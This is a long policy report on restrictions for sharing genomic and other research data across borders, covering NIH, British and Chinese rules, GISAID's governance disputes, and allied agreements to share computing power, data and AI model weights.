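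In December 2025 the NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled access. The draft covers genomes and other molecular data, health records, individual results from clinical trials, and images of the face or head. Researchers could publish such data openly only if participants explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or treaty allowed it. The draft sets no minimum number of people, so it would apply even to ten genomes. The draft would also simplify the NIH's separate policy on sharing genomic data, which would apply to studies of 100 people or more. The NIH took comments until 18 March 2026.

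### What the rules ask of allies

Allied researchers can still apply for NIH data, but users must keep to the approved project, report a breach within 24 hours and reapply every year. They may not try to identify anyone or pass the data to anyone the NIH has not approved.

Users must also meet the NIH's updated security standards, which took effect in January 2025. The benchmark is NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote for outside organisations that hold its sensitive but unclassified information. It covers matters such as logins, encryption, activity logs and physical access to servers. The December draft would accept an "equivalent" standard from repositories, so a European data centre certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 could plausibly argue that it qualifies. A small research group that runs its own server would probably have to move to its university's secure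 system or pay for a commercial one.

The draft could affect European repositories as well as individual users. An NIH-funded team depositing genomes in a foreign archive would have to choose one that reviews each request, verifies applicants' identities and restricts sharing with the six countries. An archive such as the EGA might then have to apply an American list of countries to part of its collection, although European law contains no such list.

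The Justice Department's rule affects allies through contracts. An American company that sells or licenses bulk data to a foreign customer outside the countries of concern must make the customer promise not to resell the data to those countries. An allied company that buys Americans' genomic data to develop a drug therefore has to check its own customers and partners.

### A Dutch laboratory with a partner in Shanghai

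Suppose a Dutch cancer laboratory has 3,000 American genomes from an NIH repository and 800 from its own patients. It has worked for years with a hospital in Shanghai.

| Plan | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the American genomes to Shanghai | Prohibited | The NIH bars institutions in China from the data |
| Let the hospital's staff log in to the Dutch server | Prohibited | The ban covers access, so it makes no difference that the files stay in the Netherlands |
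| Have a Chinese citizen on the Dutch staff analyse the genomes | Possible with the usual approval | The ban depends on the institution's location, not on citizenship |
| Send NIH-funded American blood samples to a Chinese sequencing company | Prohibited, with three narrow exceptions | The ban on samples covers indirect distribution |
| Exchange summary results | Usually possible | The NIH leaves most summary results open |
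| Share the Dutch patients' genomes | Outside the US rules | The GDPR and the patients' consent decide |

A visiting scientist still paid by the Shanghai hospital is a harder case. The Justice Department's rule treats employees of Chinese organisations as covered persons wherever they work, but the NIH's notice mentions only institutions. The Dutch laboratory would be wise to get a written answer from the NIH before giving the visitor a login.

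If the laboratory merges all 3,800 genomes into one file, it can no longer share that file with Shanghai, even though it could have shared the Dutch part. A generative model trained on the merged file would also fall under the NIH's restrictions on such models. The strictest contributor's rules apply to any pooled data that partners cannot separate again. The laboratory should therefore keep the American records apart and combine only the results.

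The hospital also needs the Chinese government's approval for joint research that uses Chinese patients' genetic material, so the Dutch team may be able to send summary results to Shanghai but have to wait for permission to get any back.

### The British guidance of July 2026

Until 2026, the UK relied on general advice about sharing genomic data with foreign entities. When asked in December 2025 what guidance the government had issued, the minister Dan Jarvis cited data protection law, a campaign to warn universities about risky partners, and an advice team for researchers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genomics* (2025). The Department of Health and Social Care published specific guidance on 2 July 2026.

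Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) summarises what ministers expect of four large, government-funded holders of genomes: Genomics England, Our Future Health, UK Biobank and the NIHR BioResource. The holders should provide data only through secure environments with an airlock, check both the researcher and the sponsoring organisation, and approve only projects that benefit health or the wider public. They should normally refuse applicants with a history of data breaches or misuse. Many Western universities could be refused on this last ground if holders count accidental leaks on GitHub.

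The guidance treats a login from abroad as an international transfer. If the UK has not recognised the researcher's country as having adequate data protection, the data holder must complete a risk assessment before giving access. The ministers expect genomic data to fall into the "high harm risk" category.

The British and American requirements overlap on vetting, approved purposes and secure storage, and both treat remote access as seriously as a download. They differ most on which countries to exclude. The NIH has a fixed list, while the British guidance relies on a legal test that each holder applies, so two British holders could still reach opposite decisions about the same hospital. According to *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, Our Future Health admits only researchers from places with data protection similar to the UK's, which excludes China. UK Biobank accepted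 Chinese projects, and intelligence officials expressed concern in 2025 after one in five successful applications came from China, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

The British test applies even to most universities in the US, an ally, because the UK's recognition of US data protection, like the EU's, leaves them out. A British data holder must assess the risk of admitting them under the same procedure it uses for Chinese universities, though it will presumably reach a different answer.

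The UK is stricter than the US about where researchers may keep the data. GAO reports that the NIH's repositories, apart from All of Us, let users download data and store them elsewhere. A laboratory's well-protected server could therefore satisfy the NIH but fail to meet the British guidance because it has no airlock. A British secure environment could admit a Chinese researcher after a risk assessment, but it could not give that researcher access to NIH data. Allies that want to combine British and American genomes would need to apply both the American country list and the British airlock.

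### China's revised rules

On 11 November 2026, China published revised rules on human genetic resources, which include organs, tissues and cells and the genetic information derived from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store these resources in China or send them abroad. They may use these resources for research only with a Chinese partner, and any international project needs approval from the National Health Commission, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). Exporting samples requires further approval and customs clearance. The commission says it has also simplified some procedures, which may shorten the wait for projects it favours.

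Chinese officials justify the controls with much the same arguments as American officials. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) cites the state security ministry's claim that foreign organisations have collected blood under the guise of tourism, research and medical tests. It also reports that in 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a ring that had smuggled out more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women, for over 30 million yuan. That is about $45 per sample, which suggests a trade in cheap medical tests more than espionage.

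China's controls are much broader than the American ones, which exclude six countries and leave allies free to apply. China requires permission for partners from any country. A comparison of two large health studies suggests that this reduces how widely the data are used. The China Kadoorie Biobank, a joint project of Oxford University and Chinese institutions, recruited 512,000 adults, about as many as UK Biobank and at about the same time. Moreau's rough count found more than 16,000 publications linked to UK Biobank and just over 500 linked to Kadoorie. Most of the Kadoorie papers had a Chinese co-author, and the foreign contributors came mainly from Oxford. UK Biobank also has more types of data and a simpler application process, so the export rules explain only part of the gap. But Kadoorie's scientists say that Chinese regulations limit the sharing of its genetic data.

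### The case for restriction

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, supported tighter controls in its comment on the NIH's draft. It argues that Chinese scientists can advance at far lower cost by using NIH databases than by building their own. China's drug industry is already a serious competitor. Nearly half of the new drug molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025 came from Chinese companies. The foundation also says China's biotechnology industry is inseparable from its military, so civilian research may serve military ends.

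It weighs security against cost and delay. It supports a single NIH policy partly because differing agreements raise researchers' costs, and it calls for repositories to release data immediately. But it would let individual NIH institutes ask for extra protection for sensitive projects.

The economic part of this case is strong because Chinese researchers could use American and British genomes for years while foreigners struggled to use Chinese ones. Reciprocity, as in the European Health Data Space, is an alternative to a complete ban. It would give China a reason to open its own data, although China might well refuse.

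The foundation's military argument is weaker. It cites the Chinese army's interest in gene editing and US accusations that China has not met its obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither shows that anyone used NIH data for a weapon. The foundation's most specific recent example of a security failure is a January 2026 congressional finding that Chinese military institutions had access to supercomputers through a US National Science Foundation programme. That was a serious lapse, but it involved computing power rather than genomic data.

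### The case against

The main argument against these limits came from NIH officials, who told GAO that sharing data with foreign researchers leads to discoveries that benefit the United States. They said that limits on foreigners also burden American scientists and slow their work, which could let other countries take the lead in genomics. The roughly 2,600 approvals in 2023 give some idea of what the ban stops. Most were presumably for ordinary medical research, since the committees had judged the proposed uses acceptable.

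The ban may also miss the people it is meant to stop. It relies on an institution's location, so an honest hospital in Shanghai that gives its real address loses access. But two of GAO's experts said that Chinese businesses hide their origins behind front companies and frequent name changes. The ban also does not stop hackers, who do not apply for access.

Screening partners case by case would be fairer than using a fixed list, but it takes staff. The national security office at the US health department told GAO that it had about half the people it needed, and it had not yet produced the risk standards and training that department policy required. An ally with a smaller budget could be just as tempted to use a fixed list.

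### What is known about misuse

Between July 2018 and May 2024, the NIH confirmed 40 violations of its rules on genomic data. Ten were only failures to cite a database in a publication. The others included seven cases of research outside the approved project, seven security breaches such as compromised servers, and three cases in which unapproved people used the data. According to the NIH, none of the 40 violations involved a country of concern.

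This is only partly reassuring, because the NIH did little to look for violations. It learned of them from researchers' own reports, whistleblowers and its review of annual updates. It did not check in advance whether users had encrypted the data or locked their server rooms. A researcher who secretly passed a copy to someone else would be unlikely to mention it in a progress report. GAO recommended that the NIH monitor compliance proactively, which would probably reveal more about how users treat the data than the ban does.

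The NIH also knew little about where researchers it funded sent Americans' DNA. In August 2024 it had 239 active awards to recipients or research sites in countries of concern, but it could not say which paid for genetic services. GAO identified 45 that might have done so. An online marketplace used by NIH scientists listed 42 Chinese vendors of such services, and officials did not know whether anyone had bought from them.

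Moreau, a critic of China's DNA databases, has found no substantial evidence that Chinese authorities collect foreigners' DNA profiles for policing or mass surveillance. Moreau also examined BGI's reported links with the Chinese army and found military co-authors on only 25 of 6,935 papers. Most of the 25 described ordinary medical research, and only two, on adaptation to high altitude, were worrying, because the subject matters to soldiers in Tibet. A BGI subsidiary did take part in police DNA profiling in Xinjiang, where China represses the Uyghur minority, but two American suppliers seemed at least as important there.

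Some known misuse comes from outside countries of concern. In 2024, for example, undercover footage showed a group that promotes racist pseudoscience claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data.

The clearest sign that foreigners' genetic data reached China comes from commercial testing. A screen at BGI's gene bank in Shenzhen, photographed in May 2017, showed 1.99 million samples in a global database of NIFTY prenatal tests and 1.77 million in a Chinese one. If the global figure includes the Chinese one, about 220,000 samples came from other countries. Moreau concludes that researchers in China probably had access to foreign customers' DNA profiles, and considers the privacy risk of using BGI's services unacceptable. A contract can require BGI to delete the data, but a customer abroad would be very unlikely to detect a secret copy, and BGI's managers may fear their own government more than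 a foreign court. Neither the NIH's ban on access to its repositories nor the British guidance for four research collections would protect a pregnant woman in Europe who buys such a test.

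## GISAID and the question of who controls a shared database

American and Chinese officials decide who may use many of their countries' human genomes, but most countries rely on a private non-profit organisation for virus genomes. This organisation, GISAID (the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data), opened its influenza database in 2008. In 2020 it became the main store for genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. GISAID (2026) counted 17.6 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes from 222 countries and territories by the end of January 2026.

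GISAID pools data from around the world, not only from allied democracies. China contributes data, and a scientist from its disease control centre sits on GISAID's advisory council. But public health bodies in many democracies have come to depend on it. According to GISAID, the average EU member state shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 sequences only through GISAID. That average presumably gives Malta, with about 1,000 sequences, the same weight as Germany, with 964,000, so the share for all EU sequences combined may differ. Laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) also use GISAID twice a year to choose the strains for flu vaccines.

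Privacy matters less for GISAID than for databases of human genomes, because a virus's genome reveals little about the patient. The disputes over GISAID are about credit, access and control.

### Why laboratories held back virus data

*Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) traces GISAID's origins through more than 20 interviews. Scientists worried that rivals would use their sequences to publish first. Governments did not want to be known as the source of a pandemic, and poorer ones wanted a share of any vaccine. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then had the most human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's network. Companies were using samples from affected countries to develop vaccines that many of those countries could not afford.

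In 2006, the main flu database, at Los Alamos in the United States, kept H5N1 sequences in a section that only a small group could access. Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist, turned down an offer to join the group that year and put a sequence from Nigeria in GenBank, a public US archive. Peter Bogner, a studio executive who knew media licensing, looked for data-sharing terms that reluctant contributors would accept. He provided most of the money to start GISAID and still heads it.

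### What contributors and users agree to

Suppose a laboratory in Senegal uploads a virus genome. GISAID's curators check it and release it at once, but the laboratory keeps all its rights and can later have the record hidden. To get the genome, a researcher in Canada must register under their own name and accept the access agreement. They may then publish an analysis or develop a vaccine, but must credit the laboratory and make "best efforts" to collaborate with it. They may not share the genome with anyone who has not registered.

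GISAID can suspend a user who breaks these rules, sometimes without notice. Its system is looser than controlled access to human genomes, because no committee reviews the researcher's project, but much stricter than GenBank's.

| | GISAID | GenBank |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the data | Users prove their identity and accept terms | Anyone can download anonymously |
| Time of release | Immediately after curation | The contributor can wait until a paper appears |
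| Credit | The agreement requires it | Customary, but no agreement requires it |
| Passing data on | Only to other registered users | Anyone may do so |
| Other copies | GISAID supplies none to other databases | European and Japanese archives exchange data with it |

### Whether the terms brought in more data

Indonesia resumed sharing H5N1 data in 2008, through GISAID. In 2013 China reported an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu to the WHO and, on the same day, posted the genomes from its first three known human cases on GISAID. US scientists used these data to synthesise the virus's genes within days, and Novartis quickly developed a vaccine.

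Elbe and Buckland-Merrett also searched the database in October 2016. Contributors had submitted data on only about 40% of its flu viruses directly to GISAID, which had copied the rest from public archives. Among viruses collected in the previous six months, however, contributors had submitted 93% directly.

These figures are good evidence that new data reached GISAID sooner than the open archives, which matters most in an outbreak. They are weaker evidence that laboratories would otherwise never have shared the data, since some might have submitted it to GenBank after publishing a paper. Indonesia is the most convincing case because it had openly refused to cooperate with the older system. Even there, GISAID's terms may not explain everything, because in August 2006, before GISAID had a database, Bogner persuaded Indonesia's health minister to release an important set of H5N1 sequences through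 GenBank.

The argument resumed during the pandemic. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter calling for unrestricted sharing of SARS-CoV-2 genomes, according to *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* (2021), a *Nature* news article. Sebastian Maurer-Stroh, a Singaporean bioinformatician who works with GISAID, replied that many laboratories had contributed because the agreement restricts resharing.

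### The Wuhan market data and the investigation of 2023

In its early years GISAID settled conflicts informally. When Novartis and its partners began work on the H7N9 vaccine without the Chinese scientists who had supplied the data, Bogner contacted both sides and the work went ahead with China's agreement. This approach was quick but relied on everyone trusting one person.

By 2021 that trust was weakening. *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*, in Science, reported complaints from a dozen scientists about unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters.

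In March 2023 an international group found data on GISAID from samples taken at the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases. Chinese scientists had collected the samples in January 2020. The group downloaded the data before the Chinese team had the data hidden, and reported that some samples contained the virus along with genetic material from raccoon dogs. On 21 March, GISAID accused the group of breaking its terms by publishing an analysis while the Chinese team's own paper was under review. Members of the group then found they could no longer log in.

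GISAID restored the researchers' access by the next day, after they sent proof that they had tried to collaborate, The Hindu reports. The Atlantic had already reported that they contacted the Chinese team within a day or so of finding the data. They had also promised in their report not to submit a competing paper, according to Kopp and Corin, who write for the campaign group US Right to Know. The terms protected the contributor's claim to publish first, but also let the contributor withdraw evidence on the origin of a pandemic three years after collecting it.

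A month later, *Science* published an investigation based on more than 70 sources, which the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations after Science article flags* summarises. Scientists at Scripps Research in California had published a paper suggesting that the first public SARS-CoV-2 genome appeared on a virology forum rather than on GISAID. Their data feed then stopped for about a week. On the day of publication, a GISAID representative, Steven Meyers, sent a colleague a message that included the words "I warned you". GISAID attributed the interruption to a technical problem. Some researchers suspected that Meyers was Bogner under another name, which Bogner denied.

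GISAID said it had never retaliated against anyone and that most suspensions followed breaches such as reposting data. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. But Quartz reports that GISAID still publicly maintained it had carried the first genomes. It was therefore controlling its critics' access while arguing with them about its own record.

### The four data feeds

Any registered GISAID user can look up and download sequences, but a website that tracks all variants usually needs a regularly updated file of the whole collection. GISAID supplied such feeds to selected people during the pandemic. In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID explained why it had ended four of these feeds. It did not name the recipients, but most are easy to recognise from the details and the replies.

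| Recipient | GISAID's reason |
|---|---|
| An evolutionary biologist, apparently linked to the UK's COVID-19 sequencing consortium | Shared personal login details, and data reached people who had not accepted the terms |
| Developers of outbreak.info, a US variant tracker | Kept taking data while the site was out of date for long periods |
| Developer of CoV-Spectrum, a Swiss variant tracker | Let anonymous users retrieve details of more than 17 million viruses |
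| Trevor Bedford of Nextstrain, which maps how viruses evolve | Few people downloaded the regional data packages made from the feed |

GISAID's case seems strongest against CoV-Spectrum. In a letter to the developer, GISAID (2026) argued that anyone could use a publicly posted key to rebuild complete records. If so, the site had undone the promise contributors relied on, whatever its developer intended.

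The case against Nextstrain is much weaker. GISAID stopped the feed on 1 October 2025, citing limited resources and only 88 downloads of the packages in seven months. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, reply that the feed existed to update Nextstrain's public website, which had more than 71,000 page views in the same period. They published emails showing that the feed began in January 2020 and that the packages did not begin until May. On 16 October, GISAID (2026) told Bedford that it had authorised the feed only for the packages. Yet in its November replies to Bedford and Neher, GISAID said it had agreed in January 2020 to support the site's main evolutionary tree.

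As a substitute, GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and return the finished trees, much as a hospital in a federated network runs a program sent to it. Bedford at first accepted, and GISAID complains that he never followed up. By November, Nextstrain considered the plan unworkable because its software changes constantly and it wanted to keep its analyses separate from other people's. GISAID also denied rumours that it had asked trackers for $100,000 a year, and Nextstrain removed its reference to the rumours.

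*Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Nextstrain had given up on getting the feed back. Bedford, Neher and members of the three other projects had also published a joint rebuttal. The public lost some of the best-known tools for spotting new variants in GISAID's data, but individual users could still analyse the sequences themselves. One independent analyst's dashboard, *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026), used 19,109 GISAID genomes collected between July and October 2026.

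### Who can overrule the managers

After the *Science* investigation, GISAID promised a fair appeals process. It now has a Compliance Board of three retired officials and lawyers, chosen for their expertise in fields such as intellectual property and ethics. GISAID's *Governance & Expertise* dates the board's origins to the G20 meetings of 2022. The board reviews major funding agreements and can examine suspected misuse of data, but it chooses which individual cases to take. A separate committee of three scientists appoints the scientific council, which only advises.

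The board has heard at least one appeal, from outbreak.info, and upheld GISAID's decision. This review was not very independent. GISAID says members of the same board had guided the audits that led it to end the feeds. One board member, Jörg Paura, also shares a name with a member of GISAID's executive board. If they are the same person, someone who helps to run GISAID also reviews its decisions.

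Governments have no formal say either. GISAID signs agreements with individuals, not institutions, so a national health agency is not a party even if its staff use the data every day. Germany's agriculture ministry used to host the database, which reassured many contributors, but its role had ended by 2021. GISAID's critics have no way to obtain a published review like the one that followed UK Biobank's data breach.

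### How the dependence arose

Each step towards this dependence was reasonable. Laboratories chose the database that protected them best. Health agencies and software developers then built their tools around the largest collection, which gave other laboratories another reason to use it. The agreement's ban on redistribution made contributors willing to share, but it also prevented anyone from keeping a public copy in case the relationship with GISAID broke down. This gave GISAID's managers control over everyone who relied on the data.

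Contributors can leave only by sending their sequences, which they own, to another database. This option mattered in 2009, when GISAID and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built the flu database, both claimed to own the project, according to Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy*. GISAID opened a new database in Germany and moved the sequences there with their contributors' consent. Today the same move would need the cooperation of laboratories in some 200 countries and territories, and users could not start it themselves.

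### Backups and replacements

The main working backup to GISAID is the network of open archives that includes GenBank. Nextstrain uses the network's data to update a second set of analyses every week, but coverage is patchy because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* adds that governments run these archives and could cut their funding or block access in a political dispute.

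Scientists have also built Pathoplexus, a new database that runs on open-source software called Loculus. In late 2025 it was still growing slowly and needed more money. An article in Think Global Health recommends that the WHO run its own database, perhaps using Loculus, with open but traceable access. The proposal was timely because countries were negotiating how to exchange virus samples and sequences for vaccines under the new pandemic agreement. But Indonesia's original dispute was with the WHO's own network, so the WHO would have to win the trust of the countries for which GISAID was designed.

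Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong who values GISAID, suggests the simpler change of moving sequences to an open archive once their contributors have had time to publish. GISAID's founders proposed nearly the same thing in 2006, with a six-month limit, but GISAID now says it has no plan to transfer data. Delayed release would preserve the collection if GISAID failed, but it would not help anyone track a variant that appeared last week. For that, a second organisation would have to hold a current copy under the same terms and have the contributors' permission to take over if GISAID stopped.

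## Sharing data, computing power and models for AI training among allies

Since 2023, several governments have signed agreements with one another to share resources for AI training. They have shared computing time more readily than data, and most of the agreements are statements of intent that impose no legal duties.

| Agreement | What the partners planned to share | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
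| EU–US arrangement on AI for the public good, January 2023 | Joint models in five fields, with the data left in place | No public sign of a finished joint model |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Models, datasets and computing time for research | The US suspended it in December 2025; talks resumed in February 2026 |
| US–Japan partnership in the Genesis Mission, June 2026 | Supercomputers, laboratories and expertise | Eleven joint teams; rules on data still under discussion in June |
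| EuroHPC AI Factories | Computing time | Open to researchers in several countries outside the EU |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Military technology, including AI | Joint algorithms have run on an Australian patrol aircraft |
| UK–Ukraine AI partnership, August 2026 | Battlefield images for training | Pilot projects with three British companies |

### What the United States has agreed with its allies

The US State Department and the European Commission signed the first of these agreements on 27 January 2023, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023). It covered climate forecasting, emergency response, health, farming and the electricity grid. A US official said the "magic" lay in building joint models without moving the data, according to Global Government Forum's *US and EU launch ‘first sweeping AI agreement’ to strengthen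 public services*. Leaving the data in place was sensible at the time, because the EU's highest court had struck down the Privacy Shield data transfer framework in 2020 and its replacement came six months after the signing.

The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal is more detailed. Science agencies in both countries, including the NIH, would jointly develop models and datasets for subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. Researchers would get computing time through each country's national AI research resource. But the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* creates no legal obligations and commits no money, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal.

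The United States suspended the deal three months after signing it. TRT World reports that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks. According to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*, President Trump was reportedly frustrated by a 2% British tax on digital sales and by slow progress on agricultural trade. Talks resumed in February 2026, but the revival was still partial in October, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026).

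The agreement allowed the suspension because it had tied scientific cooperation to trade from the start. A cancer project that depended on the other country's computers could therefore lose access to them in a dispute over a tax on search engines. None of the biomedical partnerships carried this risk.

Japan has a firmer arrangement. On 4 June 2026 it became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, a US programme that connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and datasets for AI research. Under the plan in the US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country contributes $500 million over five years if its legislature provides the money. Eleven joint teams get access to the department's computers and to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The combined contributions average about $18 million per team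 per year, including the value of computers, data, facilities and staff time as well as cash.

The United States and Japan had not settled how to share important data when they signed their partnership, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). They did agree to give each other's researchers the same permissions as their own. This should help most in fields such as fusion, advanced materials and particle physics, where few records are about individuals.

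### Europe's shared supercomputers

EuroHPC, an EU body founded in 2018, acquires supercomputers and gives researchers across Europe access to them. The European Commission and 37 participating states sit on its board, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC's AI Factories combine computing time with support for AI developers.

Countries outside the EU can also benefit. Britain joined in May 2024, and its researchers can use the supercomputers free of charge, according to the UK government. In October 2025 the Commission announced "antennas" in six such countries: Britain, Switzerland, Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia and Serbia. An antenna is a national centre that gives local users remote access to an AI Factory elsewhere. A laboratory in the United States would normally need a European partner.

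The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *FAQs AI Factories* describes a fairly quick procedure for granting computing time. Staff assess requests under two of the access schemes as they arrive, and requests for large projects twice a month. Many committees that control access to genomic data take longer, and a bad decision by them can permanently expose patients' genetic data. A committee that allocates computing time mainly has to decide whether a project deserves it, and a mistake wastes some hours of processing.

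The next stage is proving slower. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to build much larger "AI Gigafactories". It and some of its participating states will jointly buy computing time from them. In November it moved one of the two bid deadlines from December to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time for their budget procedures, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026).

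### Submarine sounds and battlefield images

The clearest case of allies using jointly developed AI comes from AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft ran algorithms that the three countries had developed together. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the algorithms analyse sounds from all three countries' sonobuoys (floating microphones that listen for submarines) and are meant to find submarines faster than human operators can. The partners have not disclosed whether they pooled old recordings to train the algorithms.

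AUKUS has otherwise moved slowly on technology beyond submarines, and Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* notes that this has drawn criticism. The project, which ministers announced in May 2026, is for equipment on uncrewed undersea vehicles rather than AI training.

Ukraine has gone further in sharing data. Its defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. To train a model there, a company applies, undergoes a check and signs a licence. According to Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026), the company can then train its model without seeing the sensitive raw data, so the platform is a military version of data visiting.

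The NIH excludes institutions by location, which a front company can disguise. Ukraine's criteria also cover a company's owners, ultimate beneficiaries and managers, none of whom may have ties to Russia, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Checking these people takes more work for each applicant, but it is better suited to catching one that hides its location.

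On 24 August 2026 Britain signed a declaration that is to make it the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs data. One pilot combines Ukrainian data with British software to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain is also considering using the Avengers Labs data to identify targets (Rozouvan, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026). The declaration is not legally binding, but both sides have strong reasons to keep to it, because Ukraine needs better weapons quickly and no British company could collect images like Ukraine's itself.

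### Privacy and copyright in training data

None of these agreements removes the legal obstacles to sending European health data to the NIH. The US–UK memorandum says that cooperation takes place within existing national law, and the UK–Ukraine declaration says much the same about its safeguards. A British hospital that wanted to send cancer records to the NIH under the Prosperity Deal would still need a lawful way to transfer them, and the NIH's limits on countries of concern would still apply.

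Copyright is another problem, which genomic consortia hardly faced because nobody owns the copyright in a patient's DNA sequence. If allies want to train a medical model on journal articles as well as patient records, the rules on copying those articles differ between countries. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they can lawfully read them, while companies must respect publishers' opt-outs. The British exception covers only non-commercial research. Japan allows copying for data analysis more broadly, and American courts apply the flexible doctrine of fair use. A collection that a Japanese university assembled lawfully might therefore infringe copyright when a British company copied it.

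This problem is easier to solve than that of old consent forms, because a publisher will often sell a licence that covers all the partners, while a patient who has died can no longer give consent. Partners can also keep the articles in separate files and leave them out wherever the law is unclear.

### Borrowed computers and the host's law

A country can lend computing time without giving away any of its own data, and the loan ends when the job does. But unlike a genome, which two research groups can study at once, a processor is unavailable to the lender while an ally is using it.

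An institution that borrows an ally's computing power still has to send its data to the ally's machine. A French hospital that used one of the Department of Energy's supercomputers would be sending patient records to a US federal agency. The NIH cannot sign the EU's standard contractual clauses, and presumably the department could not either. Equal permissions for visiting researchers, as in the Japanese agreement, would not remove this obstacle.

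Sending American data to the EU can also cause trouble. The GDPR applies to a data centre in the EU even if the records it processes concern Americans, and European regulators treat sending those records back to a client abroad as an international transfer. An American agency might therefore find it harder to retrieve its data from a supercomputer in Finland than to upload them.

Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory, which protects them from intruders and prevents the host's own staff from reading them. The host can still switch the machine off, however, and a regulator may consider the upload a transfer. Allies who want to share computers soon should probably start with simulations, physical measurements and synthetic records, and add patients' data only after they have agreed on the law.

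### Why weights are harder to protect

Stealing a large collection of genomes can take much longer than stealing an AI model. Copying the Pan-Cancer project's 800 terabytes of sequencing data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 74 days. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the genomic model Evo, occupies about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it over the same connection would take less than two minutes.

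Each ally that stores a model's weights gives thieves another target. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 5.9% with three holders (1 − 0.98³) and 18% with ten. The 2% is only an illustration. Real risks differ between partners, so the one with the weakest security may account for most of the total.

A stolen model can be dangerous even if it contains no personal data. Ukraine's defence ministry says the system trained on its images detects 70% of enemy targets. Someone with a copy could test camouflage against it in private until the model stopped recognising a tank. A medical model may also have memorised patient records, which is why the NIH restricts who may hold generative models trained on its controlled-access genomes.

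The safest arrangement is for one partner to keep the weights and let the others send questions to the model. But the others then depend on the host, as variant trackers depended on GISAID. To reduce this dependence, each ally can store an encrypted backup of the weights, and the partners can split the key so that any two of three can decrypt it.

A simple method for splitting the key uses a straight line. If the key is 7, the allies might choose the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first ally receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second receives 13 and the third 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key at *x* = 0. One ally alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the vertical axis at any value. Real systems apply the same principle with much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. The protection ends once two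 allies unlock the copy of the model, because anyone who can run the full model can also duplicate it.

The rules on exporting weights are unsettled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the most powerful closed models to most countries, but in May the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. Military models also face arms export controls. The UK and Ukraine's *Joint Declaration of Intent* accordingly calls for export safeguards, and it lets the two countries share results with other allies only if both agree.

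### A cancer model for three allies

Suppose France, Britain and the United States want a model that predicts which patients with a rare cancer will respond to a drug. France has 900 patients, Britain has 800 and the United States has 2,500. The American partner is a private university that also uses some genomes from an NIH repository.

The partners could copy everything to Britain, which has an adequacy decision from the EU and secure environments that could hold the records. The NIH would have to approve the British users. But American researchers who logged in would be receiving French and British data, so the university would need to sign contracts for both. The merged file would also fall under the strictest contributor's rules. Keeping the records in their home countries and training by federated averaging avoids some of these requirements and exposes less data if someone breaks in.

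| Step | Where it happens | Main legal constraint | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing records | Each country's secure environment | National health data law; NIH terms for its genomes | The data holder |
| Local training | Computers attached to each environment | The same rules | The data holder |
| Combining updates | A server in Britain | Transfer rules, if updates count as personal data | Any partner, by sending no more updates |
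| Storing the weights | One copy in each country, after tests for memorised records | Data protection law, NIH terms and the partners' contract | Any partner, before release |
| Treating patients | Hospitals in each country | Medical device law | The national regulator |

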